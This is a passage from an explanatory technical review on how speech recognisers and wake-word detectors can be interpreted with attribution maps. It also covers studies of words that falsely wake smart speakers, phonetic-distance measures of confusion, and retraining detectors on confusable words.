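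They kept only the highest-scoring 3% of cells in each map, a threshold they chose by inspecting the maps. For each phoneme, they then measured the frequencies that phoneticians consider important and counted how often these fell on one of the kept cells.

| Cue | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels, first formant | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Vowels, second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Vowels, third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
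| Vowels, fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| "sh", strongest frequency | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| "s", strongest frequency | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| "th" as in "three", strongest frequency | 23.4% | 17.6% |
| "f", strongest frequency | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| "t", strongest frequency at the release | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| "p", strongest frequency at the release | 22.1% | 22.0% |

The level expected by chance is higher than 3%, because the threshold applies to the whole sentence while the high scores are concentrated around the word. Suppose a word takes up 0.3 seconds of a three-second sentence and contains all the cells above the threshold. Those cells fill 30% of the word's part of the spectrogram, so a frequency picked at random would match about 30% of the time. Compared with that level, the first two formants and the burst of the "t" stand out clearly, but the fourth formant does not. Listeners also rely most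 on the first two formants to identify a vowel.

The timing of the high scores is consistent with this. They covered nearly the whole length of most vowels. In plosives, they covered the release more fully than the closure before it, which is often silent. They also covered more of "s" and "sh" than of "f" and "th".

For "tree" and "three", these results suggest that the recogniser uses the burst of the "t" much more than the hiss of the "th". Part of the gap comes from the measurement, since "th" has a flat spectrum and its strongest frequency is almost arbitrary. But the high scores also covered less of the duration of the "th", so the hiss probably does matter less. Fucci and colleagues think the recogniser may compensate with other cues. In a sentence, those cues could include the neighbouring words, which a keyword spotter doesn't have.

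### Why one word and not the other

A map for a correctly recognised "tree" may mark the vowel strongly, because the network would not output "tree" without it. But the vowel supports "three" just as well. To understand why the network confuses the two words, we need to know what led it to output one rather than the other, and an ordinary map doesn't separate this from everything else needed to recognise the word.

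Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, adapted SPES to this question. They call the word the model chose the target $t$ and the alternative the foil $f$. An ordinary score is the drop in the target's probability, $p(t)-\tilde p(t)$. The usual contrastive score for text models subtracts the foil's drop from the target's. Conti and colleagues instead used the target's share of the two words' combined probability:

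$$q = \frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(f)}, \qquad S = q - q_{\text{masked}}$$

Here $q$ is the share for the original spectrogram and $q_{\text{masked}}$ is the share after masking.

Suppose a network gives "tree" a probability of 0.90 and "three" 0.01. Suppose also that masking the vowel cuts both probabilities to a third, while masking the burst of the "t" changes them to 0.60 and 0.30. In this example, the burst helps the network distinguish the two words, but the vowel doesn't, because masking it leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged.

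| Masked part | Ordinary score | Difference of the drops | Change in the target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Burst | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

The ordinary score ranks the vowel first, and the difference between the drops doesn't distinguish the vowel from the burst. Only the change in share identifies the burst.

Conti and colleagues tested the method on speech translation. English speakers say "I am curious" whatever their gender, but French, Italian and Spanish often require a masculine or feminine form. For English to French, maps based on the difference between the drops were almost the same as ordinary maps (correlation 0.93), while those based on the share were quite different (0.33). When the researchers deleted the top 5% of cells in the share-based maps, more than 70% of feminine words became masculine, counting only words that the model still produced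 in one form or the other. The rate at which masculine words became feminine levelled off at about 30%. The researchers suggest that the model may produce masculine forms by default, so there would be no cue for "masculine" to delete.

The same could happen with confusable words. If a spotter output "three" whenever it detected no burst, masking parts of a recorded "three" would rarely change the output to "tree", and researchers would have to add a burst instead. Conti and colleagues mention words that sound identical, such as "plain" and "plane", as future work. Nobody seems to have published contrastive maps for a keyword spotter.

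The calculation would be simple. With softmax, the target's share depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_t-z_f)}}$$

In TensorFlow's tutorial keyword spotter, the recording of "no" scored 4.26 for "no" and 2.53 for "go", which gives "no" a share of 0.85. A contrastive map would mark the patches where masking brings those two scores closer together, regardless of how it changes the scores for the other six words.

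### Telling whether a map covers the "k"

Even a trained reader may be unsure whether a map covers a "k" on a spectrogram, whereas anyone can see whether it covers the dog in a photograph. A "k" consists of a short silence and a burst, but it also bends the formants of the vowel next to it, which helps listeners recognise it. High scores at the start of a vowel could therefore belong to the vowel or to the "k". Overlapping sounds make the map even harder to read, because one cell of the spectrogram can contain energy from several of them.

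Gupta and colleagues compared their synthetic-voice detectors with a simpler detector, trained to find a short stretch of noise that they had added to speech. The simpler detector's map clearly highlighted the noise. The maps for synthetic voices were hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance where a voice sounds fake.

Their remedy was to snap the map to phonemes. A phoneme recogniser finds where each phoneme starts and ends. The program then adds up the scores within each phoneme and keeps the few phonemes with the highest totals. To test this, they removed the marked parts of the audio and measured how far the detector's output probability fell. For speech from the synthesiser Tacotron 2, the drop was 0.00001 with one type of map and 0.10 after snapping. Removing randomly chosen phonemes already gave a drop of 0.037, so much of the improvement came from removing whole phonemes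 rather than scattered cells. Snapping also discards frequency information, because it keeps each phoneme at all frequencies, and it depends on the phoneme recogniser, which had an error rate of 24.6%.

In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) similarly average a map's scores within each phoneme to study a detector of fake speech. They warn that a high score shows where a network is sensitive but not what linguistic evidence it uses, and that the score may reflect something correlated with the phoneme, such as its length. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) scores whole words, partly because most people can't read spectrograms. Word-level scores help with sentences but not with a clip that contains only one word.

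Researchers can also play the selected parts back. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) trained a decoder to choose which cells of a recording's ordinary spectrogram to keep. The classifier should give its original answer from the kept cells but not from the discarded ones. The kept cells retain their original phases, so they can be converted back to sound without a vocoder. In a listening study, people on average preferred these sounds to those from other methods. The classifiers recognised everyday sounds, so it remains unclear whether listeners could name a phoneme from such a fragment.

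### Whether a map is faithful to the network

A map can look sensible without reflecting how the network reached its answer. Paissan and colleagues cite research in which gradient-based maps behaved much like edge detectors even after the network's weights had been replaced with random ones. This is a particular danger with speech because the edges in a spectrogram include the outlines of formants and the onsets of bursts, which a phonetician would hope to see. Agreement with phonetics is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful.

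The usual tests remove the marked parts, as in the deletion experiments above, or keep only those parts, and then check whether the answer changes. Both tests can mislead because a masked spectrogram may resemble nothing in the training data, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Fucci and colleagues reduced this risk in the SPES experiments by masking cells in the same way as during the recogniser's training. Removal can also make a correct map look wrong. When Gupta and colleagues removed the marked cells from the recordings with added noise, enough noise usually remained for the detector to find it. Similarly, a network that uses both the burst of a "k" and the bend in the next vowel may still recognise the word after losing either.

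Faithfulness tests matter even more when one kind of map is the reference for another. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) uses SPES maps as the reference for examining cross-attention, the weights that determine how much a decoder draws on each moment of the audio. Any systematic error in SPES would also affect that comparison.

Paissan and colleagues tested a classifier of 50 everyday sounds by giving it only the parts of each clip marked as decisive. With guided backpropagation, the classifier gave its original answer for only 6% of the clips. The figure was 33% with Grad-CAM, which Taylor and colleagues used for fake speech, and 42% with the trained decoder. Even with the decoder, the marked parts were usually not enough to reproduce the original answer.

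## Words that wake-word detectors mistake for their own

Attribution methods need a network's weights, or at least its scores. Makers of commercial smart speakers publish neither, so an outsider can observe only whether the device wakes up. The outsider can still play many sounds that don't contain the wake word and note which ones wake the device. These are real sounds that the detector accepts as its keyword, so they are relevant to the fourth sense of "hearing", which is whether people would also mistake the accepted sounds for the word.

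### Thirteen days of television, news and read speech

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers. Four were Amazon devices, each set to a different wake word ("Alexa", "Computer", "Echo" and "Amazon"). The speakers stood in a soundproof room about a metre from a loudspeaker, which played thirteen 24-hour samples of English TV shows, news and speech recordings twice each. A light sensor on each speaker's indicator lamp detected when it lit up. Whenever one did, the researchers replayed the passage ten times to confirm the effect. Two reviewers then checked that nobody in the passage had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

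"Alexa" had about 100 false activations, or one for every three hours of material. "Computer" had about 80, Microsoft's "Cortana" nearly 200, and "Hey Siri" fewer than ten. Many were phrases that sound like the wake word: "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer", "a city" for "Hey Siri" and "OK, cool" for "OK Google". Others were names, such as "Peter" for "Computer" and "Montana" for "Cortana". The project website of Schönherr, Golla and colleagues also lists "a letter", from an episode of *Game of Thrones*, as a trigger for "Alexa".

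The confusions depend on the language spoken. Episodes of the sitcom *Modern Family* set off the wake word "Computer" nine times in English and once in the German dub. In German, detectors easily confuse "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") with "Amazon", and in Chinese, they often confuse "dàgē" ("big brother") with "Echo".

Six hours of recorded noise, without speech or music, woke none of the devices. The seven speakers with English wake words had about 520 false activations in 312 hours of material, so if noise had woken them as often as speech did, six hours would have produced about ten. Getting none is unlikely to be luck. For "Alexa" alone the expected number is only two, so the test is weaker evidence about any single detector. Noise can occasionally wake a speaker, though, as when a ringing phone in the TV shows set off "Amazon" and a car horn set off "Alexa".

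A passage that activated a speaker once did not always do so when replayed. On the Amazon and Google speakers, around three quarters of the triggers worked in at least four of the ten replays. The detector cuts the sound into windows at slightly different points each time, and the background noise varies a little. If such small differences change the result, the sound's score must be close to the detector's threshold.

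### How far "a lesson" is from "Alexa"

To look for false wake words more systematically, Schönherr and colleagues played the speakers 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and found 826 triggers. They then asked whether a formula could have predicted these triggers from pronunciation alone.

Their starting point was the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Here the sequences are phones, the speech sounds listed in a pronouncing dictionary. If turning the wake word into another phrase takes $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions, and the wake word has $N$ phones, the distance is

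$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{s\,S + d\,D + i\,I}{N}$$

The factors $s$, $d$ and $i$ set the cost of each kind of change. In the plain version all three are 1.

"Alexa" is AH L EH K S AH, and "a lesson" is AH L EH S AH N. Deleting the K and adding an N turns the first into the second, so the plain distance is 2/6, or 0.33. The factors that best fitted the triggers were $s = 1.46$, $d = 1.30$ and $i = 0.24$, which give

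$$\frac{1.30 + 0.24}{6} \approx 0.26$$

The penalty for an extra phone is about a sixth of that for a wrong one. This makes sense for a detector that scans continuous speech, because extra sounds before, after or even within the keyword may hardly lower its score, while a missing sound removes something it was trained to find. The same calculation for three other phrases shows how much this difference matters.

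| Phrase compared with "Alexa" | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | Plain distance | With fitted factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a lesson" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| "a letter" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| "unacceptable" | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| "banana" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The first three phrases have all woken an "Alexa" device, though "unacceptable" does so only in some pronunciations. "Banana" is here for comparison. By the plain distance, "banana" is closer to "Alexa" than "unacceptable" is, because the six extra phones in "unacceptable" count heavily. With the fitted factors, "unacceptable" is closer.

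The table treats all phones alike. The full measure also weights each change according to the phones involved, with an average weight of 1, so replacing a vowel with a similar one can count for less than replacing it with a consonant. Schönherr and colleagues got these weights from a speech recogniser, by measuring how much worse its match became when they changed a phone in the transcript.

They tested the measure on each wake word after fitting the factors on the other eight. Among the 100 words nearest to "Alexa", the plain distance found 9 triggers and the full version found 24. For "Computer", the number rose from 17 to 32. But for "Cortana" it fell from 13 to 10, and for "Hey Cortana" from 9 to 6.

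Twenty-four in 100 is far above chance. Even if all 826 triggers had been for "Alexa", 100 random words would have included fewer than two of them. But 76 of the nearest 100 words did not activate the device, so being close to the wake word makes a false activation much more likely, but still less likely than not.

The test also left out the triggers that suit the measure least. Schönherr and colleagues used only the 255 of the 826 triggers that some choice of factors could place among the 500 nearest words. Some of the other 571 dropped out because the Google and Microsoft speakers each respond to two wake words, and a trigger need resemble only one of them. This kind of distance can't explain the remaining false activations. "Peter" shows how that can happen. Turning "Computer" into "Peter" takes four deletions and a substitution, which gives a distance of 0.83 with the fitted factors,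 although the end of the word was evidently enough for the detector.

Phrases that trigger a detector when spoken by a synthetic voice probably do so less often when people say them. In *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, Siegert (2021) had 76 people, mostly not native English speakers, record phrases that Schönherr and colleagues had identified as triggers for Amazon's wake words. Only 150 of the 5,251 recordings, or 2.9%, woke an Echo Dot. Recordings with a wider pitch range tended to wake it more often, while speaking speed made no clear difference. The edit distance compares dictionary entries, so it doesn't account for intonation.

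### Whether phonetic distance predicts confusion

Two other studies seem to contradict the idea that false wake words are phonetically close to the real one. The first, *LeakyPick* (Mitev, Pazii and colleagues, 2020), found 89 words that repeatedly woke an Echo Dot set to "Alexa". Of these, 52 were at a phonetic distance of 3 or more, and one was at a distance of 8. Mitev and colleagues concluded that the device responds to words very different from its wake word.

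Their distance measure is cruder than the one above. They converted each word with Metaphone, an algorithm that turns spelling into a rough code and drops most vowels, and counted the edits between codes. "Alexa" becomes ALKS and "Electra" becomes ELKTR, three edits apart. Yet the two words share the L, the vowel after it, the K and the final vowel, and "Electra" woke the device ten times out of ten. The count also isn't divided by length, and an inserted letter counts as much as a changed one, so long words such as "electrohydraulic" end up far from "Alexa" even though they start like it.

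A second difficulty is that 52 of 89 is a share of the triggers, while the question is what share of the words at each distance become triggers. A dictionary has very few words one edit away from "Alexa" and thousands four or five edits away, so distant words can make up most of the list even if they rarely wake the device. Mitev and colleagues don't report how many words they tried at each distance, so their result is compatible with a strong effect of distance.

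The second study, *FakeWake* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2021), found 965 false wake words for eight English and Chinese smart speakers. It used evolutionary search, which plays a batch of candidate words, keeps the most successful and varies them to make the next batch. The false wake words and harmless words had similar distributions of plain edit distance from the wake word, so this measure did not separate them. But the search selected words for being unlike the wake word as well as for waking the device, which weakens any link between distance and success in the final collection.

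Their own scoring suggests that most of the words are close to the wake words in pronunciation. It refines the edit distance by counting swaps between similar phonemes as smaller changes, and a score of 0 means an identical pronunciation. The false words for "Alexa" averaged about 0.15 and those for "Hey Siri" about 0.10. Many, such as "ilexsur", look strange in writing but differ only slightly from the wake word when spoken.

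More recent tests compare error rates at different distances from the keyword. They use open-vocabulary keyword spotters, which let the user type in any phrase as the keyword. A standard benchmark, LibriPhrase, pairs recordings with typed phrases and divides the non-matching pairs into an easy and a hard set by their Levenshtein distance (*Synaspot*, 2025). *Pixel-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026) reports equal error rates of about 9.6% on the hard set and 0.4% on the easy set for its two best systems, which outperform all the earlier systems it lists. A system from 2022 had rates of 32.9% and 8.4%. Errors have become much rarer on both sets, but the hard set's error rate has gone from about four times the easy set's to more than twenty times.

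Phonetic distance predicts confusion on average, but plain edit distance predicts it poorly for a particular word. The remaining errors matter because a device that listens all day needs a very low false-acceptance rate. *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (2026) sets that rate at 1%. At that rate, every conventional spotter in its comparison missed more than 80% of the keywords on the hard pairs.

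### The part of the word that decides

If overall distance is a poor guide, the detector may depend on some parts of the wake word more than others. Chen and colleagues looked for those parts. They had no access to the detectors, so they trained a stand-in built from decision trees to predict from a word's phonemes whether it would wake the speaker. The stand-in was right more than 90% of the time for most of the speakers.

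They then applied SHAP, which writes each prediction as a sum:

$$y = y_0 + \sum_j f_j$$

Here $y_0$ is the model's average prediction over all words and $f_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$, such as one property of the phoneme in a certain position. For most smart speakers, the largest contributions came from a short piece of the wake word. For "Alexa" this was the "ks" in the middle. For Alibaba's "tiān māo jīng líng", which had the most false matches (322), it was the "ian" of the first syllable. Chen and colleagues infer that the fewer parts of the word a detector depends on, the more freely the rest can vary.

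SHAP explains the stand-in model, which can give the same answers as the detector but compute them differently. Also, the search started partly from the wake word and similar words, so many later candidates would have inherited "ks" whether or not it was needed to trigger the detector.

The other two studies show that "ks" isn't necessary. "A lesson" has no K, and "a letter" has neither K nor S. In Mitev and colleagues' list, "letter" woke the Echo Dot six times out of ten and "alissa" ten times out of ten. These experiments used different devices and software versions, so the detectors may have differed. The safest reading is that "ks" makes acceptance more likely, but a good match elsewhere in the word can make up for its absence.

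The evidence for such a dependence is much stronger when researchers can examine the network's internals. *No Word Left Behind* (Liu, Huang and Quan, 2026) examined SLiCK, an open-vocabulary spotter, and found that its final step gave the first phonemes of a phrase much more weight than the later ones. A user who sets "turn the volume up" as a command may trigger it by saying "turn the volume down". On phrases built to share their beginnings, SLiCK had an equal error rate of 64.4%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues changed only the final step, giving every position the same weight, and the rate fell to 29.3% after retraining, which confirms that the uneven weighting caused much of the problem.

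They attribute the network's tendency to ignore the ends of phrases partly to the training data. In LibriPhrase, two different phrases usually diverge within the first few phonemes, so a network can do well on it without using the rest of the phrase.

### Whether people hear the wake word too

Chen and colleagues also tested their false wake words on people. For each smart speaker, they took the 20 false wake words that differed most from the real one by their own measure. Thirty-three volunteers listened to each word three times and rated how different it sounded from the real one, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar). The average rating was above 3 for most speakers, with Xiaomi's above 4 and the Amazon Echo's around 3. Chen and colleagues concluded that the words do sound different to people.

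Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, came to the opposite view after trying similar words on four commercial assistants. They write that the successful ones sound so much like the real wake words that listeners might confuse the two, but they report no listening test for this claim. Their example is "hey sirr e", which differs from "Hey Siri" mainly in its pauses. Chen and colleagues list "hey sirr e" among the ten words most different from "Hey Siri".

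The disagreement comes partly from the question asked. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a listener can notice that a word sounds odd and still believe the speaker meant to say "Alexa". The volunteers also knew the wake word, unlike the listeners in the metamer experiments. Without that knowledge, many people might still hear "Alexa" in slight variations like "ilexsur".

Ordinary phrases are clearer evidence that detectors and people disagree. The reviewers who checked the television passages heard half a minute of context, sometimes with subtitles, and counted a trigger only if the wake word was absent. Nobody following a conversation would take "a city" for "Hey Siri", partly because people can use the rest of the sentence, which a small wake-word detector can't. People who heard only the second or so that woke the device might make some of the same mistakes.

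### Training on confusable words

Chen and colleagues also used false wake words to improve detectors. Since they couldn't retrain a commercial one, they used Mycroft Precise, an open-source detector, and trained it separately for five wake words. They found false wake words in a list of 498 dictionary words, retrained each detector on them, and then tested it on nearly 50,000 other words.

| Wake word | Other words accepted before retraining | After retraining |
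|---|---|---|
| "Alexa" | 22.89% | 0.25% |
| "Athena" | 17.67% | 1.18% |
| "Hi Xiaowen" | 11.65% | 0.20% |
| "Computer" | 10.04% | 0.02% |
| "Hi Mia" | 5.62% | 0.00% |

Chen and colleagues report that the retrained detectors reject over 97% of false wake words, although the figures for "Athena" work out at 93%. None of the detectors became less accurate on the ordinary test recordings, and three improved slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that false wake words lie close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection and therefore help a network learn where that boundary should be.

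The first "Alexa" detector was very weak, though. It was trained on 296 recordings of the wake word and 399 of human and environmental noise, so it had little opportunity to learn how "Alexa" differs from other words, and it accepted more than one word in five. The commercial speakers had only 826 triggers between them in the test with 50,000 synthetic words, so they have less room to improve.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Generating TTS Based Adversarial Samples for Training Wake-Up Word Detection Systems*, started with a better detector and a harder test. Their wake phrase was "ni hao, mi ya" ("Hello, Mia"), and 30 people recorded about 16,000 clips of similar phrases, such as the wake phrase with a syllable missing. On ordinary recordings, the original detector missed 0.4% of wake phrases, with one false alarm an hour. When the similar phrases were added, limiting it to 20 false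 alarms an hour required a threshold so strict that it missed 68.6% of wake phrases.

Training on artificial near misses, some spliced together from recordings and others generated by a speech synthesiser, reduced this to 16.9% but raised the miss rate on ordinary recordings from 0.4% to 3.3%. When the detector also received an input indicating whether the audio was artificial or recorded, the two rates fell to 9.8% and 0.5%.

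This kind of training has become common. *CORD-KWS* (2026) describes an open-vocabulary spotter trained with four confusable phrases per keyword, drawn from the keyword's 32 nearest phonetic neighbours. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) reports that the training set for a small device had a separate class of "confusers", such as "hey dobby". The choice of examples still matters. When Liu and colleagues added phrases with shared beginnings to the training data, SLiCK's equal error rate on the single words of Speech Commands rose from 8.0% to 25.9%. The rate for their version with equal weights rose less, from 8.9% to 18.8%.

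### Catching the mistake after the device wakes

Some recent systems check for the detector's mistakes after the device wakes. Sowański and Leszczyński (2026), in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, use the context of the conversation to separate commands from speech meant for somebody else.

Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), who work at Samsung, still describe false wake-ups as "a persistent challenge" in *Not All Speech Is Intent*. They studied 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which people had labelled 1,309 as unintended. That proportion depends on how the company assembled the collection, so it is not the rate of false wake-ups in homes. In their system, a language model classifies each activation as intended or unintended from the transcript, the sound and the situation. A second component learns from what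 users do next, such as saying "stop" or ignoring the reply.

Saraswat and colleagues tested the second component on 180 cases that the language model had got wrong, all from sessions the component had not learned from. It corrected 54% of them. A test made up only of mistakes can't show how often the component spoils a correct decision, but the wider results give some idea. On the most difficult recordings, which included cases the component had learned from, the system at one setting stopped 41% of unintended activations with the component and 25% without it. It also accepted 93% of genuine requests, up from 89%. At a more lenient setting, the system stopped fewer unintended activations with the component (43%) than with the language model alone (55%).

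These results don't show whether today's smart speakers still mistake "a lesson" for "Alexa". Schönherr and colleagues, whose examples mostly date from 2019 and 2020, warn that manufacturers keep changing the models. No one appears to have repeated the 11-speaker measurement on current devices.

### What a yes or no can and cannot reveal

Activation maximisation follows a gradient, which a device that only shows whether it has woken doesn't provide. Nearly any small change to a sound leaves the result the same, so researchers can't tell which change would bring the sound closer to being accepted. They have to try many sounds instead, and they can only find triggers among the sounds they try. The word lists and evolutionary searches above produced only sounds that a speech synthesiser could pronounce, so these experiments had a strong built-in prior for speech.

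An activation also shows only that the score passed the threshold. Replaying a sound ten times gives a rough idea of how far above the threshold it scores, but a word that activates the detector every time may still score lower than the keyword. False activations therefore can't show whether the keyword is the sound that scores highest. They don't show which part of "a lesson" triggered the detector either, though a contrastive map could if the detector's scores were available.

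An advantage of these mistaken words is that each has activated a working product after travelling through the air of a room. Many are also accepted by a second detector, a larger model that the major manufacturers run on a server to check each activation. Schönherr and colleagues found that for many wake words this model accepted about half of the false activations, though for "Cortana" it accepted only 8 of 197. By contrast, a second classifier rarely recognised the keyword in sounds that Soomro and colleagues synthesised without a prior, and even with their speech prior "up", "tree" and "go" drifted towards other words. A phrase that two models accept is more likely to resemble the keyword in a way that isn't specific to one model, although a manufacturer may well train both models on the same recordings.

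Image classifiers also mislabel ordinary inputs, such as a photograph of one antelope species that they assign to another, and anyone can collect such mistakes without access to the network's internals. An evolutionary search that needs only the classifier's outputs would also work on pictures. But every English word is a sequence drawn from about 40 speech sounds, or phones, so a program can rank an entire dictionary by distance from "Alexa" and test the nearest words first. Pictures have no comparable alphabet, so a researcher would have to choose some other measure of similarity between photographs, often one computed by another network.
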